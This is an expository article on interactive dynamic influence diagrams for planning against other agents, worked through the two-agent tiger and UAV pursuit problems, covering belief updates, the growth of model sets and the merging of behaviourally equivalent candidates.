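# Planning against agents whose behaviour is unknown: interactive influence diagrams and learned opponent models

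## The planning problem and the two standard test problems

An interactive dynamic influence diagram (I-DID) is a graphical model that one agent uses to plan a series of decisions in an environment it shares with another agent. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, in practice a computer program or a robot. The planning agent is called the subject agent, *i*. The other agent, *j*, may be an opponent, a partner or a bystander with its own goals.

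The method plans from *i*'s perspective, predicting what *j* will do and computing *i*'s best response. Classical game theory would instead look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also presents I-DIDs as an alternative to game-theoretic modelling. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005, gave two reasons for preferring this approach. A game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium strategy gives no guidance against a player who does not follow it.

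Each agent has to predict the other's move because the two act simultaneously and neither sees what the other does. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models*, give the example of a ground force that schedules its patrols around criminal activity without knowing how the criminals will react. They add that partners can be just as hard to predict if privacy keeps them from sharing their plans.

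### Belief and expected utility

The tiger problem, from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), puts a single agent in front of two closed doors. Opening one door earns a reward of 10, and opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, brings a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it then hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

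The environment is partially observable, which means the agent never observes the state (tiger left or tiger right) directly, only signals that depend on it. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every signal. If the two states are equally likely at first, one growl on the left raises the probability of "tiger left" to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

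The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. This exceeds the certain payoff of −1 for listening only when *p* is above 0.9. One growl is therefore not enough to justify opening the door (at 0.85 it is worth −6.5), but two matching growls are (at 0.97 it is worth about 6.7). An agent planning several decisions adds up the expected payoffs over its horizon *T*, the number of time steps it plans for. Listening lowers this total by 1 but can improve later decisions, so it has no benefit on the last step.

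Now suppose that *j* faces the same doors, and that whenever either agent opens one, the tiger's location is redrawn at random for the next step. After hearing one growl on the left, *i* listens again and hears another on the left, but *j*, unseen, opens a door in that same step. Only the second growl is evidence of the tiger's new location, so *i*'s belief that the tiger is on the left should be 0.85 rather than 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is −6.5 rather than 6.7. *i*'s best third action therefore depends on what *j* did at the second step, even though *i* hears the same growls in either case.

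In symbols, after *i* takes action $a_i$ and receives observation $o$, its new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') \propto \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j)\, O(o \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, b(s)$$

Here $b$ is the old belief, $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, $O$ gives the probability of the observation, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The prediction of *j*'s action enters through the factor $\Pr(a_j)$, which this form treats as independent of the state. The full version in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also tracks what *j* has probably heard and come to believe.

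### Influence diagrams and policy trees

An influence diagram represents a decision problem of this sort as a graph without cycles. Ovals are chance nodes, which stand for uncertain quantities such as the state and the observation. Rectangles are decision nodes, and diamonds are utility nodes, which hold the payoffs. An arc into a chance node means that the node's probabilities depend on the node at the arc's tail, and a table gives these conditional probabilities. An arc into a utility node means that the payoff depends on the node at the tail. An arc into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node at the tail when it chooses.

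In an influence diagram for a single choice in the tiger problem, made after one growl, arcs run from the tiger's location to the growl, from the growl to the decision, and from both the location and the decision to the payoff. No arc runs from the location to the decision, which is how the diagram represents partial observability. Decision analysts devised the notation in the 1970s, and it is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses a causal version with the same kinds of variable.

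A dynamic influence diagram repeats the graph once per time step and links the copies. *Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows the arcs for three steps. The state at time *t* depends on the previous state and action, and the observation at *t* depends on the current state and the previous action. The agent chooses its action based on that observation and its own previous action, and the reward depends on both the state and the chosen action. The interactive version adds a model node, which holds the candidate models of *j*, and a chance node for *j*'s action.

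The solution of a dynamic influence diagram is a policy tree, a plan with an action at each node and a branch for each observation that might follow. If *j* plays the tiger problem as though it were alone, with *T* = 3 and an even initial belief, the root of its tree is "listen". A growl on the left and a growl on the right both lead to "listen" again. Each of these nodes also has two branches, giving four leaves. The leaf is "open right" after two growls on the left and "open left" after two on the right. One growl on each side returns the belief to 0.5, so the other two leaves are "listen".

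This tree has seven action nodes and is one of the 2,187 trees that three actions and two observations allow at this depth. The two growls agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so *j* expects a total reward of −1 − 1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 2.7. No other tree does better from a uniform initial belief.

A policy path is one route from root to leaf. With L for listen, GL and GR for the growls, and OL and OR for opening a door, the path on which *j* hears the tiger twice on the left is

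(L, GL, L, GL, OR).

In the 2022 paper, Pan and colleagues call this a behaviour sequence and define the policy tree as a set of such sequences. Much of the later work relies on their point that *i* needs to know how *j* behaves, but not how *j* arrived at that behaviour. A correct policy tree is therefore as good a hypothesis about *j* as a full account of *j*'s beliefs and payoffs.

### The two-agent tiger problem

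Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi devised the two-player game sketched above. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, reprint its numbers in an appendix, and the worked examples from here on use that specification. There are two states and three actions for each agent. The payoffs to *i* are the same whatever *j* does:

| Action of *i* | Tiger left | Tiger right |
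|---|---|---|
| Open left (OL) | −100 | 10 |
| Open right (OR) | 10 | −100 |
| Listen (L) | −1 | −1 |

So *j* can hurt or help *i* only by moving the tiger. If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is. If either opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or right door next.

The two-agent game keeps the growls, which remain 85% accurate, and adds a second sound that gives *i* information about *j*'s action. When *i* listens, it also hears a creak from the left (CL), a creak from the right (CR) or silence (S). The correct sound is a creak from the door *j* opened, or silence if *j* listened. *i* hears the correct sound with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. Two growls and three door sounds make six possible observations for *i*. For instance, if the tiger is on the left and both agents listen, *i* hears a growl on the left and no creak with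 probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. If *i* opens a door, all six observations are equally likely, so the observation carries no information about the tiger or *j*.

Agent *j* has only two observations, the growls. In the simplest version, *i* models *j* as playing the original one-agent game, without taking *i* into account or listening for *i*'s doors.

The creaks are useful only in combination with a prediction of *j*'s action, and a modest change in that prediction can change *i*'s best action. Suppose that *i* puts 0.85 on "tiger left", listens, and hears a growl and a creak, both from the left. If *i* is certain that *j* was listening, the creak must be a false alarm, the belief rises to 0.97, and opening the right door is worth 6.7. If *i* instead gives *j* a probability of 0.1 of opening each door and 0.8 of listening, the belief rises only to 0.896, opening the right door is worth −1.4,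 and *i* does better to listen again. With this second prediction but silence in place of the creak, the belief would have been 0.969 and the door worth opening.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the figures 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for a *j* that has one step left and whose belief is unknown to *i*, since such an agent opens a door only when its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9. They compared an *i* that treats these figures as constant background noise with an *i* that models *j* explicitly. At a horizon of one step, the two do equally well. At two steps, the explicit model does better because it allows for *j* behaving differently on its last move, and at three steps the gap widens. By the second step of a three-step game, the explicit model can assign a probability of about 0.97 to *j* listening, while the noise model still assigns 0.8. The calculation assumes, however, that *i* knows everything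 about *j* except its belief.

Published versions of the game differ, sometimes in ways that change what it tests. In 2003, Nair and colleagues introduced a cooperative variant that researchers who plan for whole teams have used widely. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes this variant as having no creaks, so each agent has only two observations, the growls. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) states that both agents are penalized when either opens the wrong door.

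The rules of the tiger problem vary even within the I-DID literature. In both papers by Pan and colleagues, the agents share the gold if they open the right door together. In *Modelling other agents through evolutionary behaviours* (Zeng, Ran and colleagues, 2021), the tiger eats both agents if one of them opens the tiger's door alone, and the agent has five observations. Zeng and Doshi give *j* six observations in one figure but use two in their experiments. Sharing the gold makes *i*'s payoff depend directly on *j*'s action, so rewards cannot be compared between papers whose rules differ.

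### The UAV pursuit problem

The second test problem is larger and openly competitive. An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), the subject agent, must catch a fugitive on a grid before the fugitive reaches a safe house. Each agent has five actions. It can move in any of the four compass directions or stay put to listen. Each agent also has four possible observations, from which it learns whether its target (the fugitive for the UAV, the safe house for the fugitive) is to the north, to the south, elsewhere in the same row, or in the same square.

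For the chaser, a state is the fugitive's position relative to the chaser's own. On a 5 × 5 grid the fugitive can be anywhere from four rows above to four rows below, and the same goes for columns, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 states. Zeng and Doshi also use a 3 × 3 grid, which gives the chaser 25 states. The fugitive does not know where on the grid it is, so it has one state per square, 25 on the larger grid and 9 on the smaller.

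In their specification, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.67 and otherwise ends in one of the other neighbouring squares. Listening returns the correct observation with probability 0.8, and observations made while moving are random. The chaser receives a reward of 50 for a capture and −5 for any other action, so a failed three-step chase totals −15. The fugitive is unaware of the chaser and can sense the safe house only from an adjacent square.

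The observations are much coarser here than in the tiger problem. "North" also covers north-west and north-east, so even a correct reading of it fits 36 of the 81 relative positions on the larger grid. The chaser has to guess where the fugitive is heading and get there first, rather than simply follow its readings. In Zeng and Doshi's simulations, the fugitive always acted on one of the chaser's 30 models of it, and on the 3 × 3 grid those models produced only 16 distinct behaviours. The chaser started roughly between the fugitive and the safe house, but still caught the fugitive in only 65% of runs, and the fugitive escaped in 25%.

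This problem also has variants. Zeng and colleagues let both agents observe the safe house and each other, and in the 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, the two aircraft receive signals of each other's relative position. There are still five actions and four observations, but being able to sense its pursuer makes the fugitive a different opponent.

### When the true behaviour is not on the list

In all these calculations, the truth about *j* was among the possibilities *i* considered. Much of the I-DID literature makes that assumption. Conroy, Zeng and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Behaviors in Agents Systems with Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* that the method required someone to know the other agent's models in advance and encode them by hand. That is a serious obstacle when the other agent is, for example, a human player in a strategy game.

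The tiger problem shows how *i* can go wrong when *j*'s true behaviour is not on its list. Suppose the list holds two trees for *j*, the careful one described earlier, which opens a door only after two matching growls, and one that listens at every step. The real *j* listens once and at the second step opens the door opposite the growl. Neither tree on the list has *j* opening a door at that step, so $\Pr(a_j)$ is zero for both doors and no creak, however clear, can affect *i*'s belief about the tiger. After two growls on the left, *i* opens the right door expecting a value of 6.7, but the true expected value is −6.5.

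If the list also includes the gambler's tree with a weight of one third, a creak from the right lowers the belief to 0.87, so *i* listens and loses only 1. One extra tree solves the problem, but *i* would have had to think of it before play began. Nor can *i* list every tree, because the diagram soon becomes too large to solve. The problem is therefore to decide what the subject agent should plan against when the other agent's true behaviour may not be on any of its lists.

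## Building and solving the subject agent's diagram

An I-DID begins as an ordinary influence diagram for *i* alone. The modeller adds candidate models of *j*, solves each one and turns the solutions into probability tables, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi, Zeng and Chen, 2009) set out this procedure, refining a diagram that Polich and Gmytrasiewicz had introduced. It also defined the single-step version, the interactive influence diagram (I-ID).

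### Adding the other agent

In the tiger problem, the tiger's next location and *i*'s next observation depend on *j*'s action as well as *i*'s, so the modeller adds a chance node, $A_j$, to *i*'s diagram, with arcs into the location and observation nodes. *j*'s choice is uncertain to *i*, so the modeller draws it as an oval, like the growl, rather than a rectangle.

An I-DID takes the probabilities for $A_j$ from the model node, a hexagon that contains the candidate models, whereas the noise model uses fixed figures. A dashed arrow from the hexagon to $A_j$, called the policy link, shows that *j*'s action depends on which candidate is correct. An ordinary arc runs from the state to the hexagon because *i*'s weights on the candidates may differ between states.

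The next step is to solve every candidate. Suppose *j* has one step left and *i* considers three candidates, which differ only in the probability *j* assigns to the tiger being on the left.

| *j*'s belief in "tiger left" | *i*'s weight | Open left | Listen | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

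With a belief of 0.95, opening the right door is worth 110 × 0.95 − 100 = 4.5, compared with −1 for listening. With a belief of exactly 0.9, both actions are worth −1. When actions tie, Doshi and colleagues give every optimal action the same probability. The bottom row is the distribution that goes into $A_j$.

The hexagon and the dashed arrow are shorthand for ordinary parts of an influence diagram. One chance node, $Mod[M_j]$, has the candidates as its possible values and *i*'s weights as its probabilities. Each candidate also has its own chance node, which holds one row of the table above. The table for $A_j$ uses the value of $Mod[M_j]$ to select a row, so if the value is "candidate 2", $A_j$ copies candidate 2's row. Once these nodes replace the hexagon, standard software can solve the diagram, such as HUGIN EXPERT, a commercial program that Zeng and Doshi mention.

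The software looks ahead to every belief that *i* could hold at the last step and picks the best action for each. It then works backwards, choosing at each earlier belief the action with the highest immediate payoff plus expected later payoff. This avoids comparing whole plans. With six possible observations, a three-step policy tree for *i* has 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 action nodes, so with three actions there are 3⁴³ trees, about 3 × 10²⁰. In a single-step tiger game, the calculation would not use $A_j$, because *j* cannot affect *i*'s immediate payoff, but the node matters from the second step on.

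### The model update link

Between steps, *j* acts, makes an observation and updates its beliefs, so the candidates must change too. The model update link, a dotted arrow from one step's model node to the next, represents this change. It involves listing the candidates that could describe *j* at the next step and computing *i*'s weights on them.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give an example in which *i* knows that *j* starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Both agents listen. *j* hears a growl that *i* does not hear, and its belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15, so *i* now has two candidates for *j*'s belief instead of one. *j* is more likely to have heard the growl on the tiger's side. Before accounting for its own observation, *i* therefore assigns probability 0.425 to each of the two cases in which *j*'s belief favours the correct side (tiger left and *j* at 0.85, tiger right and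 *j* at 0.15), and 0.075 to each of the two in which it favours the wrong side.

*i* hears a growl on the left and no creak. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, and the probability it assigns to *j* also thinking the left is more likely rises from 0.5 to 0.745. *i* learns about *j*'s belief from the growl alone, because both agents were listening to the same tiger.

To build the link from ordinary parts, the modeller adds a chance node for *j*'s observation. The next step's $Mod[M_j]$ then depends on the current candidate, *j*'s action and *j*'s observation. Each combination of these determines the new candidate, so the node's table contains only zeros and ones. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) illustrates the construction with two candidates that become four.

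### How fast the set of candidates grows

If there are $|M|$ candidates now, and *j* has $|A_j|$ actions and $|\Omega_j|$ observations, there can be at most

$$|M| \times |A_j| \times |\Omega_j|$$

candidates after one step. Over a horizon of *T* there are $T-1$ updates, so the last model node can hold up to $|M|\,(|A_j||\Omega_j|)^{T-1}$. In the tiger problem *j* has three actions and two observations, so each step can multiply the set by six. In the UAV problem, with five actions and four observations, the factor is 20. The table starts from six candidates in each problem and compares this bound with the count when every candidate has a single best action.

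| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, upper bound | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Tiger, one best action each | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| UAV, upper bound | 6 | 120 | 2,400 |
| UAV, one best action each | 6 | 24 | 96 |

The bound allows for a candidate that is indifferent among all its actions, but usually one action is best and the candidate splits only by observation. Even this lower count can be too high, because different histories may lead to the same belief. If *j* starts at 0.5 and listens twice, it can hear four sequences of growls but reach only three beliefs, 0.97, 0.5 and 0.03, since a growl on each side cancels out. If *j* opens a door, the tiger's location is redrawn and the next growl carries no information, so *j* returns to 0.5 whichever growl it hears. Modellers can also merge candidates that differ in belief but behave identically, as the next section explains.

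The bound also depends on the version of the problem. *Toward data-driven solutions to interactive dynamic influence diagrams* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the UAVs five observations, which raises the two UAV bounds to 150 and 3,750.

Growth is still exponential when each candidate has one best action, and it soon became a practical obstacle. Doshi and colleagues solved the tiger problem exactly with 100 initial candidates in 14 seconds for two steps, 33 for three and 84 for four. The running time rose by a factor of about 2.4 per step, much closer to doubling than to the sixfold growth of the bound. At five steps the program ran out of memory on a computer with one gigabyte. More memory would not help much, because the bound is already 960,000 with six UAV candidates and a horizon of five.

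### Updating the weights on the candidates

The weights change by Bayes' rule, together with the belief about the state. Let $b(s, m)$ be the probability *i* gives to state $s$ and candidate $m$ together. After *i* takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$,

$$b'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s,\,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, \delta(m, a_j, o_j, m')$$

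$\Pr(a_j \mid m)$ is candidate $m$'s predicted probability of $a_j$. As before, $T$ and $O_i$ are *i*'s tables for the state and for its own observation. The last sum is over *j*'s possible observations, and $\delta$ is 1 if candidate $m$ becomes $m'$ after *j* does $a_j$ and observes $o_j$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose *i* considers two simple candidates for *j*. The listener listens at every step, and the opener opens the right-hand door at every step. Neither reacts to its observations, so the last sum drops out. Before *j* arrived, *i* heard one growl on the left, so it starts with a probability of 0.85 on "tiger left". It gives each candidate a weight of 0.5. *i* then listens, and hears a growl from the left and a creak from the right.

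If *j* is the listener, the tiger has stayed where it was and the creak is a false alarm, which has probability 0.05. If *j* is the opener, the tiger's location has been redrawn and the creak is correct, which has probability 0.9.

| Candidate and tiger's new location | Before the sounds | Growl left | Creak right | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener, left | 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.0181 | 0.074 |
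| Listener, right | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Opener, left | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.1913 | 0.785 |
| Opener, right | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.0338 | 0.139 |

The opener's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.074 + 0.785, or about 0.86. This is hardly more than before *i* listened, because the location indicated by the first growl is probably out of date.

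The creak changes what *i* should do if it has one action left. The growl alone would raise the belief in "tiger left" to 0.92 and lower the opener's weight to 0.40, since a second matching growl is more likely if nobody has moved the tiger. Then *i* should open the right door, which would be worth 1.4. The creak lowers the belief to 0.86 and the door's value to −5.5, so *i* should listen, which is worth −1. If *i* had heard silence instead of the creak, the opener's weight would have fallen to 0.04 and the door would have been worth 6.2.

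The weights can also change *i*'s best action when its belief about the tiger is fixed. Suppose *i* is 92% sure that the tiger is on the left and has two steps left. If it opens the right door now, it expects 1.2, and then listens on the last step for −1, a total of 0.2. If it listens first, the result depends on *j*:

- Against the listener, a second opinion is valuable. Another growl on the left raises the belief to 0.98, and the plan of listening and then opening only if the growl agrees is worth 5.4.
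- Against the opener, the tiger's location will be redrawn before *i* can use what it knows. One fresh growl is never enough to justify opening a door, so *i* ends up listening twice for −2.

*i* should therefore wait if *j* is the listener and open at once if *j* is the opener. With both candidates in the model node, *i* should open once the opener's weight reaches about 0.66.

Candidates may differ in what *j* wants as well as in what it does. Doshi and colleagues tested this in a public good game, in which two players choose in each round whether to pay into a common pot that benefits both. Neither sees the other's choice, but each receives a noisy signal of whether the pot is plentiful or meagre. One candidate for *j* gets a high return from the pot and contributes, and the other gets a low return and mostly does not. A subject agent that was unsure which candidate was right did not contribute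 in the first round. In the second round, it contributed if the signal was "plentiful" but not if it was "meagre". It reciprocated without being programmed to, because the signal changed the weights it gave the two candidates, which changed its best response.

The update only shifts weight among the candidates in the model node, so it cannot compensate if the true behaviour is missing. Chen, Doshi and Zeng, in *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces*, note that any bound on the set of candidates is arbitrary. Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improved decisions for unknown behaviours in interactive dynamic influence diagrams*, still call unknown behaviour a long-term challenge for I-DIDs.

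### Interactive POMDPs

The same planning problem has an older formulation that doesn't use a graph. The standard description of the single-agent tiger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of a list of states, actions and observations, tables for how the state changes and what the agent observes, and a reward for each state and action. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended it to the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) by replacing each state with an interactive state, a pair $(s, m)$ of a physical state and a model of *j*. With two tiger locations and six candidate models there are 12 interactive states, and *i*'s belief is a distribution over them. The update formula above is their belief update in slightly simplified notation.

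They assumed that *i* can neither change nor observe *j*'s model directly. So *i* can influence what *j* believes only by changing something *j* might notice, and can learn about *j* only from the effects of *j*'s actions, such as creaks.

An I-DID is the graphical version of an I-POMDP, and every part of one has a counterpart in the other. $Mod[M_j]$ and the state node together hold the interactive state, the model update link carries out the belief update over models, and the utility node is the reward function. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) discusses I-DIDs alongside networks of influence diagrams, an earlier formalism by Gal and Pfeffer in which each node is a diagram of how some agent sees the game. Doshi and colleagues observe that an I-ID is one kind of network of influence diagrams, although such networks are usually solved for an equilibrium, which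 a later section compares with best-response planning.

The graph saves work when the state has several parts that do not all affect each other. In the public good game, the state consists of *i*'s private funds, with 6 possible levels, and the common pot, with 11. An I-POMDP treats these as 66 joint states and needs a transition table with 66² × 4 = 17,424 entries. In the I-DID, the private funds do not affect the pot's next level and *j*'s action does not affect *i*'s private funds, so two tables with 72 and 484 entries are enough. On a reduced version of the game, the I-DID took 0.5 seconds to solve and the I-POMDP took 12. On an online shopping problem with one state variable, the I-DID took 0.2 seconds and the I-POMDP took 0.4, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to more efficient programming. The tiger problem also has a single state variable, so the graph makes it easier to read but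 not much easier to solve.

Neither form avoids the growth in candidates. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full belief with a random sample of interactive states and updates only the sample. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs. According to Doshi and colleagues, it is less useful for an I-DID because the program still generates an exponential number of models when it extends the diagram over several steps.

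### Levels of nesting

So far *j* has ignored *i*. If *j* also plans against *i*, its candidate model is itself an I-DID, with a hexagon that contains models of *i*. The levels of nesting are usually numbered from 0. A level-0 model of *j* is an ordinary influence diagram, in which *i* is absent or appears only as background noise. At level 1, *i* plans against level-0 models of *j*. At level 2, *i* plans against models of *j* that contain level-0 models of *i*, and so on. A program solves the levels from the bottom up, since each level needs the predicted actions from the one below.

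One level is enough for *i* to learn from *j*'s choices. Doshi and colleagues changed the tiger game so that *i* heard growls correctly only 65% of the time and *j* 95% of the time. They also gave the tiger a 95% chance of staying put after someone opened a door, because copying *j*'s door would be pointless if the tiger usually moved. *i* considered two candidates for *j*, one that began 90% sure of "left" and another 90% sure of "right". In the third step, *i* opened the door that *j* had opened if its own evidence agreed. When *i* could not interpret growls at all, it copied *j* regardless.

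To exploit such a follower, *j* needs a level-2 model. In another version, the tiger never moves and *j*'s payoff is its own reward minus *i*'s. *j* is 99% sure that the tiger is on the right and expects *i* to listen first and then copy whatever door *j* opened last. If *j* opens the left door first, it expects 9.9 and then gains nothing more, because *i* copies it and their payoffs cancel. The deceptive plan is to open the right door first, at an expected loss of 97.9. *i* then copies that choice while *j* switches to the left door and expects 107.8, which brings the total to the same 9.9.

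With these payoffs, the two plans tie however confident *j* is. The example therefore shows that a level-2 model can represent a plan to mislead, but it gives *j* no reason to prefer such a plan, although Doshi and colleagues present it as the emergence of deception. In their online shopping example, deception is the seller's best plan. The seller delivers two good items so that the buyer will pay in full, and then sends a poor one. However, the researchers had first reduced the penalties for cheating and given the seller a strong preference for that outcome.

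The nesting of *i* modelling *j* modelling *i* has to stop somewhere, because each level needs the solution of the one below and there must be a bottom level to solve first. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add that an agent with unlimited foresight would have to model the other agent's model of itself. They compare this impossibility to the halting problem, in which no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. They therefore fix a finite number of levels. As a result, *i* may mispredict a *j* that reasons more deeply than *i*'s models allow. For instance, a *j* that deliberately opens the wrong door to mislead *i* does not fit any level-0 candidate that wants the gold.

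The amount of computation is a second reason to stop early. With *M* candidates at each level, solving a level-*l* problem requires solving on the order of $M^l$ single-agent problems. Ten candidates per level give about 10 problems at level 1 and about 1,000 at level 3, not counting any growth over time.

### Decision problems and policy trees as candidates

A candidate in the model node can be a decision problem or a policy tree. A decision problem specifies *j*'s belief, actions, observations, payoffs and how *j* thinks the world works, and the program derives *j*'s behaviour by assuming that *j* chooses well. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this an intentional model. Their other category, the subintentional model, predicts *j*'s actions from its past observations without giving *j* beliefs or goals. A policy tree written down directly is subintentional, as are simpler rules such as "every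 action is equally likely".

A correct policy tree predicts *j* over the planned horizon as well as a decision problem does, because both give $A_j$ the same probabilities. In their 2021 paper, Pan and colleagues therefore put policy trees directly into the model node and skip *j*'s decision problem. Each node of a tree has only one action, so these candidates split only by observation.

A tree that responds to observations also lets *i* infer what *j* observed from what *j* did. Suppose the tree has *j* listen once and then open the door opposite the growl. A creak from the right at the second step suggests that *j* heard the tiger on the left at the first step. To turn this into a probability, *i* needs to know *j*'s hearing accuracy but not its preferences.

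A decision problem supports more inferences than a policy tree because it includes *j*'s reasons for acting. If *i* plans for more steps, or if the payoffs change, the program can solve the same candidate again, whereas a three-step tree contains nothing about a fourth step. A decision problem also gives *i* a forecast for situations the modeller did not anticipate. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe an *i* that hears a creak and concludes that *j* has just opened a door. A rational *j* now has no idea where the tiger is, so it will listen for the next two steps and the tiger will stay put. Two new growls from the same side are then enough for *i* to open the other door, even if they contradict what it believed at the start. If *i*'s only candidate is the opener from the earlier example, the same creak instead leads *i* to predict that *j* will open a door again at the next step. A tree could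 include the rational response to an opened door, but only if someone had written or learned those branches.

These inferences depend on the modeller supplying *j*'s payoffs, its initial belief and the accuracy of its hearing, and assuming that *j* is rational. Pan and colleagues argue that these quantities are hard to determine in practice. If they are wrong, the program will derive the wrong behaviour and *i* will plan against it with misplaced confidence. A tree avoids those assumptions. It also ends the nesting, because it contains no model of *i*. It can still describe a *j* that reasons about *i* at several levels, as long as the actions in the tree are the ones such a *j* would take.

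However, the tree must be complete. Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that an I-DID cannot use a tree in which some observation has no action attached, because the corresponding entries in the table for $A_j$ would be empty. A complete three-step tree has 7 action nodes in the tiger problem and 21 in the UAV problem with four observations. A five-step tree has 31 and 341 respectively, and the modeller has to fill every node for every candidate.

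## Writing candidate models by hand, merging duplicates and replacing poor ones

In the older procedure, an expert describes *j*'s decision problem once, with its actions, payoffs and observations, and makes many copies that differ only in *j*'s starting belief. A program solves each copy to produce a complete policy tree, so the expert only has to choose the beliefs and doesn't fill in the trees node by node. In the tiger problem a belief is a single number, so evenly spaced values such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are enough. On the 5 × 5 UAV grid, the fugitive's belief is a distribution over 25 squares, which is much harder to cover evenly. *A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Conroy, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) used 20 models of the fugitive in its experiments on that grid, with different beliefs about the fugitive's starting position.

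A longer list is more likely to include the true behaviour, but the candidates multiply at every step. Most of the research on hand-written candidates has therefore been about shortening the list with little or no change to *i*'s plan.

### Merging candidates that behave alike

Two candidates are behaviourally equivalent if solving them gives the same policy tree. Agent *i* gains nothing by telling them apart, so the program keeps one and gives it the combined weight of both.

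In the tiger problem, a wide range of beliefs can lead to the same tree. Suppose *T* = 3 and *j* starts with probability *p* that the tiger is on the left. A growl on the left multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and a growl on the right divides them by the same number. Two growls on the right therefore divide the odds by about 32. *j* then opens the left door only if its belief is below 0.1 (odds below 1/9), so the starting odds must be below 3.57, and *p* below 0.78. By symmetry, *j* opens the right door after two growls on the left only if *p* is above 0.22. One growl on each side returns the belief to *p*, and *j* listens.

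Throughout this range, opening a door a step early is worse than listening again. Even at *p* = 0.78, a first growl on the left raises the belief only to 0.95. At that belief, opening the right-hand door at once and then listening is worth 3.8, while listening first is worth 6.2. Every starting belief between 0.22 and 0.78 therefore gives the careful tree from the first section. The table covers beliefs that favour the left, and the results for beliefs that favour the right mirror it.

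| Starting belief in "tiger left" | *j*'s behaviour over three steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.78 | Listen twice, then open a door only if both growls came from the same side |
| 0.78 to 0.90 | Listen twice, then open the right door only after two growls on the left |
| 0.90 to 0.997 | Listen. After a growl on the left, open the right door at the second or third step (a tie). After a growl on the right, listen again and open the right door only if the next growl is on the left |
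| Above 0.997 | Open the right door once, at any of the three steps (a tie), whatever the growls |

If *j* splits ties evenly, all the starting beliefs between 0 and 1 produce just seven behaviours.

Suppose an expert writes six candidates, with beliefs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85, and gives each a weight of 1/6. The first five produce the same tree, so the program merges them, leaving two candidates with weights of 5/6 and 1/6. If the candidates also agree on how well *j* hears, merging loses nothing, because the five make identical predictions and no observation could have shifted weight from one of them to another.

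The saving grows at later steps. Without merging, the three model nodes hold six, 12 and 24 candidates, as in the previous section. With merging, they hold two, three and three. After the first growl, the two trees each have two continuations, but they share one, which is to listen again and open the right door only if there is another growl on the left. By the last step, only three behaviours are possible (open left, listen, open right), however many candidates the expert wrote.

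An earlier method, from Zeng, Doshi and Chen's *Approximate Solutions of Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Model Clustering* (2007), groups candidates with similar beliefs and keeps a constant number of representatives at each step, which stops the growth. But closeness of belief doesn't reliably predict behaviour. In the example, beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same tree, while 0.77 and 0.79 give different ones. The program also has to generate all the new candidates before it can group them, which limits how much memory the method saves.

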